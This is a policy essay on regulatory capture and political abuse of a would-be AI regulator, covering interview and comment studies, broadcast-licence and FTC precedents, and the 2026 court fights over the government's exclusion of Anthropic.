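Kevin Wei, then a fellow at the research organisation RAND, conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. He spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics or researchers, people at six American civil society organisations, three European think-tank staff and one British policy expert. The team did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei showed each interviewee a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered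 most in AI.

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings, host dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or equip researchers who inform policy | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or select what officials learn | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' deference to experts and famous executives | 7 |
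| Media capture | Influence press coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Fund campaigns, offer speaking slots | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Stall the work of standards bodies and agencies | 1 |
| Information overload | Bury officials in material | 1 |

Agenda-setting came first because it happens before anyone has drafted a rule. Interviewees described companies telling officials that regulation would mean losing the race with China, or steering discussions into technical detail that outsiders cannot follow. The former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Companies' voluntary safety policies can also set the agenda, since legislators tend to start from what already exists. Academic capture does not require anyone to change an opinion. University researchers often need a company's computers to study large models, so they study questions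 that interest the company.

Some of the examples involved people moving between government and industry. Cédric O, a former French minister known as a critic of the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the European AI Act that would have covered the company. Interviewees disagreed about how much this "revolving door" mattered in the United States at the time, though several expected it to matter more once there were rules to interpret.

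Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. The majority were more worried about weak or absent rules than about strict rules that keep competitors out. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them played the idea down. This is evidence against the usual libertarian version of the argument, but seventeen interviews cannot refute it. The sample was not random and included many people whose work is to argue for oversight. Being shown a list of channels probably shaped the interviewees' answers. The counts record how many people thought a channel important, not how often it changed a law. No comprehensive AI law was yet in force, so nobody could have seen a licensing office being captured.

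Interviewees also disagreed about what the public interest was. They named 14 goals for regulation, and only preventing harm came up in most interviews. Someone who ranks innovation first will see capture in a rule that someone who ranks safety first considers a success.

### Public comments and the limits of counting influence

A larger study tested one of these channels. When an American agency proposes a rule, it normally has to invite and consider written comments, and scholars have worried that companies win by supplying more technical material than anyone else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

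Businesses cited fewer sources than most other organisations. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and civil society groups 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Organisations of all kinds commonly cited their own work, but 38 of them, including universities and campaign groups as well as companies, accounted for 55% of these self-citations. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea that industry captures regulators by having better information.

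The researchers could not measure whether the comments changed any rule. A company may also give an agency valuable information from its own records without citing anything. The earlier research they review found that businesses have disproportionate influence over final rules. If that holds for AI, the influence must come from something other than citations. Private meetings are the obvious candidate. Wei and colleagues report that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry hired 85% of them.

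The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* examined 100 articles published around the negotiation of the European AI Act and three international AI summits, and found 249 cases that fit known patterns of corporate capture. The paper is useful as a catalogue of tactics, but it doesn't follow that the tactics worked in each case, and journalists write about lobbying more readily when it looks sinister.

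### Do companies want regulation?

In June 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory evaluations of frontier models. Stigler's theory of regulation suggests how this could benefit OpenAI, which already evaluates its models, while some of its competitors would have to start. The former staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues described this strategy, in which a large company turns its existing practices into law, spends little more itself and forces others up to its level. But a company that believes its technology is dangerous would make the same request, since it could not safely slow down to run tests while its competitors skipped them. A federal rule might also spare it from following a different law in each state.

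OpenAI's earlier conduct is inconclusive evidence of regulatory capture. In 2022 it lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose models such as its own out of the AI Act's high-risk category. Time magazine revealed this in June 2023, when Sam Altman was touring foreign capitals and calling for regulation. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047. That bill applied only to very expensive models, so it would have done little to hinder small competitors, and OpenAI's opposition looks more like an ordinary wish to avoid costs and liability. *Law Proofing the Future* notes that in a March 2025 submission, OpenAI recommended that the government ban models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company it called "state-controlled". DeepSeek was a possible security risk, but it was also a commercial threat because it gave its models away. In the same submission, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws.

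Much of the industry's election money has gone to opposing regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its founding donors included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave in a personal capacity. The fund first targeted Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. But Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

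The capture theory can explain any donation after the fact if Anthropic's donation is taken to show that it wants rules to keep out competitors, and Andreessen Horowitz's that it wants to escape rules. The spending does show that the industry is divided in what it expects from regulation, which counts against the claim that AI companies in general are asking to be regulated for their own protection. A critic who suspects that a particular rule is a product of capture has to show how it would affect competitors and safety.

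### Capture by securing no rules

An industry can also profit by keeping regulation weak or preventing it, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls corrosive capture. In the years before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing eleven workers, staff at the federal Minerals Management Service accepted meals and gifts from the companies they inspected. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) treats the agency as a textbook case, citing falsified safety records and inspection reports that officials approved without real scrutiny. The companies wanted the agency to leave them alone rather than to keep out newcomers.

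AI companies can seek the same result by more respectable means. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies use privacy technology, evaluations and alignment methods partly to influence the law. A company that has built its own tests can tell legislators that voluntary standards are enough. The tests may be good, but legislators still need some way to check them.

A libertarian can object that the state does a company no favour by leaving it alone, so calling this capture assumes that regulation was due. The objection holds when there are simply no new rules, because companies remain under the same law of fraud and negligence as everyone else, but it fails when the industry asks the state to act on its behalf. In 2025 several large technology companies and investors supported a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, with no federal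 safety rules to replace them. The proposal would have used federal power to protect an industry from the voters of fifty states. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 after governors, state legislators and child-safety groups campaigned against it, an example of Olson's scattered public organising.

### No regulator, or a better one

Carpenter and the historian David Moss edited the main scholarly reply to Stigler, *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). They complain that writers often diagnose capture simply because a rule pleased an industry. Carpenter's stricter standard requires an accuser to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the change and did something capable of causing it. Few accusations meet this standard. Even the capture of the oil regulator is disputed. In the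 same book, Christopher Carrigan argues that its neglect of safety owed much to politicians of both parties, who wanted more drilling and the revenue it brought, and to Congress, which had made one agency responsible for both collecting that revenue and policing safety.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the industry has made the regulation worse but it is still better than none. Suppose a testing rule prevents $10 billion in expected harm from AI, but the leading companies have shaped it to reduce competition, so customers pay $3 billion more. The rule is captured, yet abolishing it would leave the public $7 billion worse off. If it prevented only $1 billion in harm, abolishing it would be right. Stigler's theory predicts costs like the $3 billion but does not estimate the harm prevented,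 which is what people in the AI debate disagree about most.

Libertarians also argue for abolition on the grounds that courts are harder to capture than agencies. An agency that oversees one industry meets the same few companies every week, whereas a judge applies the same negligence law to trucking firms, hospitals and software developers. No single industry has much to gain by bending a rule that covers everyone. This is an advantage of general law, although industries do persuade legislatures to exempt them from it. *Law Proofing the Future* itself criticises Section 230, the 1996 statute that protects websites from many lawsuits over what their users post, as a departure from general law. The cap on nuclear operators' liability is another such departure. Without a regulator to lobby, an AI industry could spend its money on seeking similar protection.

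People who would keep a regulator see capture mainly as a reason to be careful about which powers it gets. Stigler expected industries to most want the power to decide who may enter a market, so licensing carries more risk than a duty to publish test results. Wei and colleagues recommend government technical staff who do not depend on companies for information, independent funding for researchers and auditors, and stricter rules on officials who leave to work for the industry. They admit that these rules can make it harder to hire technical staff, because engineers are less likely to join the government if they can never return to a company. Most of their interviewees doubted that making lobbyists disclose more would be enough.

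Each of these measures makes the regulator more independent of the companies, but may also leave the companies less able to resist a president who wants to use the regulator against them. Stigler's theory was not designed to address this danger of politicisation.

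## Politicisation: when officeholders turn a regulator to their own ends

Politicisation is the use of a regulator's powers to reward or punish people for their political loyalty or views, rather than to serve the regulator's legal purpose. Outsiders may struggle to recognise it because a politicised decision can look just like an honest one. Suppose an AI regulator refuses to let a company release a model. If a competitor steered the regulator towards refusing, the cause is capture. If the testers misread their results, the cause is incompetence. If voters have just elected a president who promised stricter rules on biological weapons, and the regulator applies those rules to everybody, the cause is democratic direction, which is what elections are for. The refusal is politicised if the regulator acted because the company's chief executive gave money to the president's opponent, or because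 the model gives answers the president dislikes.

Capture and politicisation can occur together. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale predicts that the new Congress may look into companies' donations to the White House ballroom project. If a donation bought a company gentler treatment from a regulator, the company would have captured the regulator and the president would have politicised it.

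A useful test is whether officials would have made the same decision if the company had backed the other party. American courts ask something similar when someone claims that officials retaliated against them for their speech. Under a 1977 Supreme Court ruling, officials who acted partly from a forbidden motive can still win if they prove that they would have done the same without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the evidence is usually the timing, what officials said about their reasons, and how they treated similar companies. An official who mistreats supporters and opponents alike would still pass the test.

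The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, provided a fairly clear case in 2026. In April its chairman, Brendan Carr, ordered eight television stations owned by ABC to apply early to renew their licences. The renewals were not due to begin until at least 2028 (Commander, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*, 2026). No major broadcaster had received such an order in 50 years (Advanced Television, *Broadcasters worry ABC early licence review sets dangerous precedent*, 2026). The order came a day after President Trump and his wife called on ABC to fire the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. Carr said it arose from an investigation of diversity policies at Disney, ABC's parent company, and from Disney's evasive replies. He also argued that the FCC had not yet decided anything about the licences (Hearn, *Disney Is Fighting FCC 'At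 the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court'*, 2026).

On 25 November a federal judge, Loren AliKhan, stopped the review, writing that "This is not a close case" (Kunzelman and Bedayn, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*). AliKhan is a Biden appointee, her ruling is preliminary, and the FCC maintains that she is wrong about the facts and the law. But Carr's explanation does not account for the timing, or for why a dispute over documents needed a remedy unused for half a century. It is hard to believe that the FCC would have ordered the review if Kimmel had mocked Democrats in his monologues instead.

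### Broadcast licences as a precedent

Officials of both parties had used broadcast regulation this way before. In the 1960s, people working for President Kennedy and the Democratic Party encouraged complaints against conservative radio stations under the fairness doctrine, an FCC rule requiring broadcasters to air opposing views on controversial issues. Bill Ruder, a Commerce Department official at the time, later said the strategy was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to go on. The FCC abandoned the doctrine in 1987.

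President Nixon used television licences against the Washington Post. In September 1972, while the paper was investigating Watergate, a White House tape recorded him predicting that it would have "damnable, damnable problems" because the company that owned it also had television licences to renew. His allies then challenged the licences of two of the company's stations, both in Florida. The company kept both licences but spent more than $1 million on lawyers.

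Within days of Trump's return to office in 2025, Carr revived three complaints that the outgoing Democratic chairwoman of the FCC had just dismissed. They concerned ABC, CBS and NBC stations and accused the networks of favouring Democrats. He did not revive a fourth, about a Fox station, which she had dismissed at the same time. The complaints made different legal arguments, so they are not perfectly comparable. In September, after remarks by Kimmel, Carr told an interviewer that broadcasters could act or there would be more work for the FCC. "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," he said. That day Nexstar, a station owner that needed the FCC's approval for a $6.2 billion takeover, dropped Kimmel's show, and ABC suspended it until the following week. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, compared Carr's words to a mobster's.

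People disagree about how much such threats achieve. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, called the agency a "paper tiger" after AliKhan's ruling and urged broadcasters to fight. But by then ABC had spent seven months under review, and its lawyer described the wait as sitting with its "head on a guillotine", according to CBS News' *ABC asks federal judge to block FCC's early license review* (2026). ABC called the retaliation "a signal to every media company in the country" in a filing quoted in MediaPost's *ABC Blasts 'Extraordinary And Unprecedented' FCC License Probe* (2026). Smaller broadcasters might well give in sooner than Disney, ABC's owner.

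An AI licence would give officials similar leverage if companies had to apply again for each new model. Frontier developers release models every few months, whereas a television licence lasts eight years, so an AI regulator would have many more chances to make a company wait. But a safety law could give the regulator much less discretion than the FCC has by specifying the tests a model must pass. The FCC decides whether a licence serves the "public convenience, interest, or necessity", a phrase that can cover almost anything.

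### Firing the people in charge

Presidents influence a regulator most directly by choosing who runs it. Congress tried to limit this by creating commissions with members from both parties, whom the president could fire only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). In March 2025 Trump fired both Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition and consumer fraud. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of any of the three failings.

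Rebecca Slaughter, one of the dismissed FTC commissioners, sued and lost by six votes to three in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (29 June 2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, that officials who exercise it do so on his behalf, and that he must therefore be able to dismiss them at will. The majority held that the FTC does executive work when it writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that Congress and presidents had long agreed to keep some decisions from depending on "who is disfavored or owed a favor" by those in office.

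The ruling leaves agencies little independence from the president. The Congressional Research Service (2026) concludes in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* that the president can now probably remove the members of dozens of commissions at will. The Federal Reserve is the main exception. The majority distinguished executive power from work that is only "investigative and informative". An AI office that only tested models and published the results might therefore keep some protection, but one that issued licences almost certainly would not.

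Congress can still make abuse harder. The Senate can reject nominees, and a statute can require a commission to have a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority of votes, before it acts. In a commission split three to two between the parties, a rule that four must agree would give the minority a veto. But the president could fire the minority members and leave their seats empty. The commission could not then act, which would suit a president who wanted to protect a friendly company.

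Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but devoted much of his separate opinion to the danger the ruling creates. He wrote that a business "out of favor" with the White House might survive an FCC investigation, then face an FTC rule against one of its ordinary practices, and then a workplace-safety case. Agencies acting together could do what none could do alone. The ruling doesn't change the position of the federal offices that have dealt with AI so far, because those in the Commerce Department and the Department of War already answered to the president.

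### Budgets, vague laws and investigations

Congress and the White House can also control a regulator through its budget and staff. In 1980 Congress let the FTC's funding lapse, briefly closing the agency, after businesses complained about several of its plans, including limits on advertising to children. Budget cuts work well for protecting companies from enforcement, but they are a poor way to punish a single company because they weaken the regulator against everyone. Gorsuch adds that the White House now reviews the proposed rules of many formerly independent agencies, and that in 2026 the administration made tens of thousands more federal workers easier to fire.

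Vague laws make politicisation easier to hide. The FTC can forbid practices that are "unfair or deceptive", and an official who picks a target for political reasons can usually find a practice that fits that description. Amodei does not define "unacceptable risk", so the term has the same weakness.

Selective investigation can hurt a company that has done nothing wrong, because it must still pay lawyers and hand over documents. It is also hard to prove, as conservatives' best-known complaint about the Obama administration shows. In 2013 an inspector general found that the tax agency had picked out groups with names like "Tea Party" for extra scrutiny when they applied for tax exemption. A second report, in 2017, found that staff had also searched for left-wing terms such as "progressive". The agency had still treated many conservative groups badly, and the government apologised to them that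 year. But the case for politicisation had looked conclusive for four years without a full comparison of how the agency treated each side.

### Procurement and the order against "woke AI"

Trump's order against "woke AI" is a much harder case than the ABC review. On 23 July 2025 he directed federal agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A vendor that violated them could lose its contract and have to pay for removing the model. The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models should not promote. It did not restrict what companies sell to other customers, and it cautioned against government regulation of models in the private market.

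Supporters could point to Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers when users asked for historical images. Google apologised for the failure. A government that buys software to answer factual questions has good reason to want accurate answers, and choosing what to buy is an ordinary executive decision. Critics replied that developers rarely train separate models for the government, so a condition on federal contracts can change the models everyone else uses. They also doubted that officials whom the president can dismiss at will would judge a model's neutrality impartially.

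The test here is whether an agency would also reject a model that leaned towards the president's views. The neutrality principle should exclude models that lean either way, although the order named only an ideology he opposes. In the months after he signed it, the government's purchasing agency made models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI available to federal offices. xAI's model, Grok, had praised Hitler two weeks before the order. Officials may have been lenient towards xAI because its owner, Elon Musk, had paid for much of Trump's campaign, or they may have been lenient towards every company. Naming only one side's ideology is a reason for suspicion, but officials could abuse the order much more easily than anyone could prove they had.

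### A new mission for the AI Safety Institute

The change to the AI Safety Institute is easier to defend. When Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, he complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. He kept its voluntary agreements with developers, but told it to examine foreign systems and to resist foreign rules that burden American companies. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) describes its new focus as demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

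The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's AI order, so voters could have expected a change of this sort. Giving the centre a new mission that applies to every developer is democratic direction, even if the mission is unwise. It would become politicisation if the centre treated the models of the president's allies more leniently. WilmerHale expects Congress to ask whether changes of leadership and staff have reduced the centre's independence, which is a sensible question. The episode also suggests that defenders of oversight cannot count on an agency to keep doing the work they created it for, since Lutnick did not need a vote in Congress to change the centre's mission.

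### Jawboning

Jawboning is informal government pressure on a private firm, backed by an open or implied threat. Officials may criticise companies and try to persuade them, so courts have to decide when persuasion becomes coercion.

The leading case concerns Maria Vullo, who regulated insurance in New York under a Democratic governor. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that after a school shooting in 2018 she offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) explains that lower courts had weighed an official's tone, her power over the firm, whether the firm felt threatened, and whether she mentioned consequences. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court accepted these factors as guides and held that, if the allegations were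 true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. Justice Sotomayor, who would rarely agree with the NRA, wrote the opinion. But in 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from paying damages because the law had not been clear enough at the time.

Many conservatives had hoped for more from a second case that year, *Murthy v. Missouri*. Two states and several social media users accused Biden officials of pressing platforms to remove posts, including posts about Covid. The Court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not shown that the officials caused their injuries, so it did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. Two months later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote to Congress that senior officials had "repeatedly pressured" his company for months to remove Covid content. He added that the decisions were Meta's own.

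In December 2024, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee accused the Biden administration of pressing AI developers to control bias and misinformation. In 2023 the White House had obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers, including one to prioritise research on bias and discrimination. Marc Andreessen said that officials had told him in private meetings that a few large companies would dominate AI under government control and that he should not fund start-ups. His account rests on his own recollection. There is considerably more evidence that the administration wanted to influence what AI models produce than that it threatened any developer, though a company that expects new regulation may comply without an explicit threat.

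### Counting future presidents

Libertarians usually advise people to judge a power by imagining their opponents holding it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Misalignment by design* applies this advice to AI, which it calls "too politically irresistible" for governments to leave alone. It predicts that every faction will want to control the technology, and claims that even campaigners against data centres want to run them rather than stop them. That seems unfair to many local opponents, who just don't want a data centre nearby.

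The risk grows with time because a regulator remains after the president who created it leaves office. Suppose each presidential term has a 20% chance of bringing in a president who would abuse the regulator. The chance of getting at least one such president in five terms is then 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

| Chance of an abuser in each term | At least one in five terms | At least one in ten terms |
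|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% |

Nobody has measured the 20% chance of abuse per term, and the calculation assumes that each term is independent of the last. However, presidents win re-election and parties keep their habits, so abusive terms probably come in clusters. If the same kind of president governed for all five terms, the chance of ever having an abuser would be only 20%, but any abuse would last twenty years. Clustering therefore makes the argument sound less alarming, though on average one term in five would still be abusive.

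If courts stopped half of would-be abusers, the chance of abuse would fall to 10% per presidential term and 41% over five terms. Voters might also punish abuse, or a sunset clause might end the regulator's powers sooner. But each president who gets away with abuse makes it easier for the next. Gorsuch also points out that Congress can hand over a power by a simple majority but will probably need two-thirds of each chamber to take it back over a president's veto. This is a good reason for legislators to consider how later presidents could use a law before passing it.

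The same arithmetic applies to the dangers a regulator is meant to prevent. If each term had a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe that only a regulator would stop, the chance over five terms without a regulator would be 23%. A 67% chance of some political abuse might be worth accepting to avoid that, depending on how bad the abuse was. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten thousand would reach the opposite conclusion.

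### Experts and public opinion

One way to protect a regulator from presidents is to put experts in charge whom presidents cannot fire. The majority in *Slaughter* objected that such experts answer to nobody the public elects. Gorsuch illustrated the problem with William Humphrey, whose dismissal from the FTC led to the 1935 ruling. Humphrey was a former Republican congressman who had lost a Senate race and had close ties to the lumber industry, which the FTC had investigated. The law was meant to insulate experts from politics, but in his case it protected a political appointee from a president whom voters had just elected to change policy.

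Elections give a single company little protection. Few people will choose a president based on how the FCC treated Disney, and some will approve of the treatment. Gorsuch concluded that accountability to voters cannot be the only safeguard, and that Congress should write the rules itself and leave disputes to judges and juries. His remedy is close to the classical liberal one, since it reduces officials' discretion instead of depending on more trustworthy ones.

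The public seems more willing than libertarians to trust government with AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of imaginary AI policies. People in the United States, Britain, Germany and China preferred government authority to self-regulation by technology companies. Brazilians slightly preferred the companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Across all seven countries, the preference for government authority was only about a quarter as large as the preference for safety over innovation (12 percentage points), and it disappeared for AI in the workplace.

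These results make it hard to claim that officials are imposing AI regulation on an unwilling public. But respondents chose between government regulation and self-regulation, and many libertarians would prefer courts and general law to either. Respondents also did not have to imagine a president they disliked controlling the regulator. Americans may want the government to control AI but be wrong about how it will use that power.

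### Whether refusing to create a regulator protects anyone

A government can abuse its power without an AI regulator. The United States had no AI licensing agency in 2026, yet the administration used its purchasing and export powers against Anthropic. Vullo did not regulate the NRA's advocacy, but allegedly targeted it by pressuring insurers she did regulate. If presidents already have all the powers they need to punish companies, refusing to create a regulator gives up its protection against dangerous AI without reducing the risk of abuse.

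The history of broadcasting suggests that needing a licence leaves a business more exposed to political retaliation, even when the government already has plenty of other ways to cause trouble. Nixon controlled the tax agency and the Justice Department, but when he wanted to hurt the Washington Post in 1972 he thought of its television stations, because a newspaper does not need a licence. Trump has sued newspapers, but no agency can order a newspaper to reapply early for permission to publish, as it can a broadcaster.

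The leverage a president would gain from an AI regulator depends on the regulator's powers. A rule that every developer must publish its test results would add little, but an agency that approves each model and can stop a company's internal training would add a great deal. Export controls and federal contracts reach that training only indirectly.

A regulator could even reduce abuse if its procedures replaced informal pressure. ABC won partly because the FCC had issued a formal order that a judge could examine and block. AliKhan refused ABC's further request to forbid all informal threats because the network had not specified what they might be. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* failed because they could not trace the effects of private conversations. But a new agency would not bring this benefit if the president kept all the old powers, because he could use whichever power was easiest, as Gorsuch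 feared.

Refusing to create a licensing agency would therefore protect AI companies from one additional threat but not from existing ones. Libertarians who want more protection also have to persuade Congress to limit export controls, procurement and informal pressure, as Londoño has proposed.

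## How the US government used its power over AI companies in 2026

The federal government used two of its existing powers against Anthropic in 2026. In February, after a dispute over a military contract, it used its power as a customer to shut the company out of government work. In June it used export controls to restrict the company's newest models. It also set up what it described as a voluntary scheme for testing models before release.

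### The contract with the Department of War

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of War gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting weapons choose and kill targets without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the department used the model.

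That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told officials to put a similar clause into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Amodei explained in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered several times to help the department change suppliers.

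The department understandably did not want a supplier to decide which lawful operations could go ahead. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this complaint to the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

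Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the armed forces to use and the second that it was too important for them to lose. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

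### The ban and the "supply chain risk" label

President Trump answered on social media the next afternoon. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave the Department of War and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

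The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies cut off Claude within days. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, and Michael wrote the official justification for it the following Monday, in a four-page memorandum that called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On the Wednesday, the day Anthropic received formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close".

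More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures, if they stayed in force, would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Much of the loss would come from contractors and other private firms, so the government could do far more damage this way than by cancelling its own orders.

On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite decisions. It filed two cases because the department had relied on two statutes, and Congress requires challenges under one of them to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington.

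| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | Suspended the measures on 26 March | Refused on 8 April to suspend the exclusion |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September, by two votes to one |

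In March, Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction, which protects one side while a case continues. It blocked the measures Trump and Hegseth had announced but left the department free to change suppliers by ordinary lawful means. The government appealed without asking for an emergency suspension of the order, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

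The D.C. Circuit was less willing to intervene. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of managing the military's AI supply during a war. Anthropic was therefore protected through the summer from the government-wide ban, but not from exclusion under the 2018 Act.

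### What the California court decided

Lin ruled on 27 August without a trial because she found no real dispute about the important facts. She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process, and exceeded the powers Congress gave the government.

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. If it did, the government had to show that it would have done the same anyway. Lin relied mainly on what officials had written. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology", and Michael had cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memorandum as one reason the risk had grown. Government lawyers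 answered that the department would have seen the same risk in a company that refused its terms quietly. Lin rejected this argument because the department had accepted the same two restrictions for two years, given Anthropic a top-secret clearance, and never recorded a supply chain concern about it.

Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as a customer than when it regulates the public. Lin thought the February measures were more like regulation, because they interfered with business between private companies and made an example of Anthropic. She added that Anthropic would win even under the test that applies when the government is a customer. At oral argument she had asked the government's lawyer whether the government could end a contract solely to stop a company criticising the president, and he would not answer yes or no.

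The due process ruling was based on the government's failure to give Anthropic proper notice. Officials had damaged the company's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work, but did not show it their factual case until after it sued. Lin thought an earlier hearing could have prevented a serious mistake. Michael had warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. But Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and the department tests each new version before using it. Michael repeated the claim in a sworn statement on 17 March but left it out of his next one, a week later. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version.

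Opponents of licensing expect this kind of ignorance from regulators, and it occurred in a department that had been using Claude for well over a year. But one letter to Anthropic could have corrected it. Requiring the department to hear from the company first would have helped more here than a general rule against government involvement in AI.

Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at hidden sabotage by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. The department had also skipped steps required by the law and its own regulations. Hegseth told Congress that no less intrusive measure was available, without discussing any alternatives. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence but came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The government conceded that no statute let Hegseth forbid contractors to do business with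 Anthropic, but it declined to accept a court order against that ban.

Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering every agency to stop using Claude, because the company had not identified a clear enough limit on those powers. She also rejected some claims about agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. She did not decide whether the government had discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint, which would have been a different constitutional violation from retaliation.

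Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defended the department the next day in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He agreed with Lin that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security", but argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This is a good argument for changing suppliers, which both Lin and Anthropic accepted the department could do, but a much weaker one for forbidding a contractor to use Claude in its civilian business.

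### What the Washington court decided

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion of Claude under the 2018 Act, which covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour with "noble intentions", but held that manipulation requires no bad motive.

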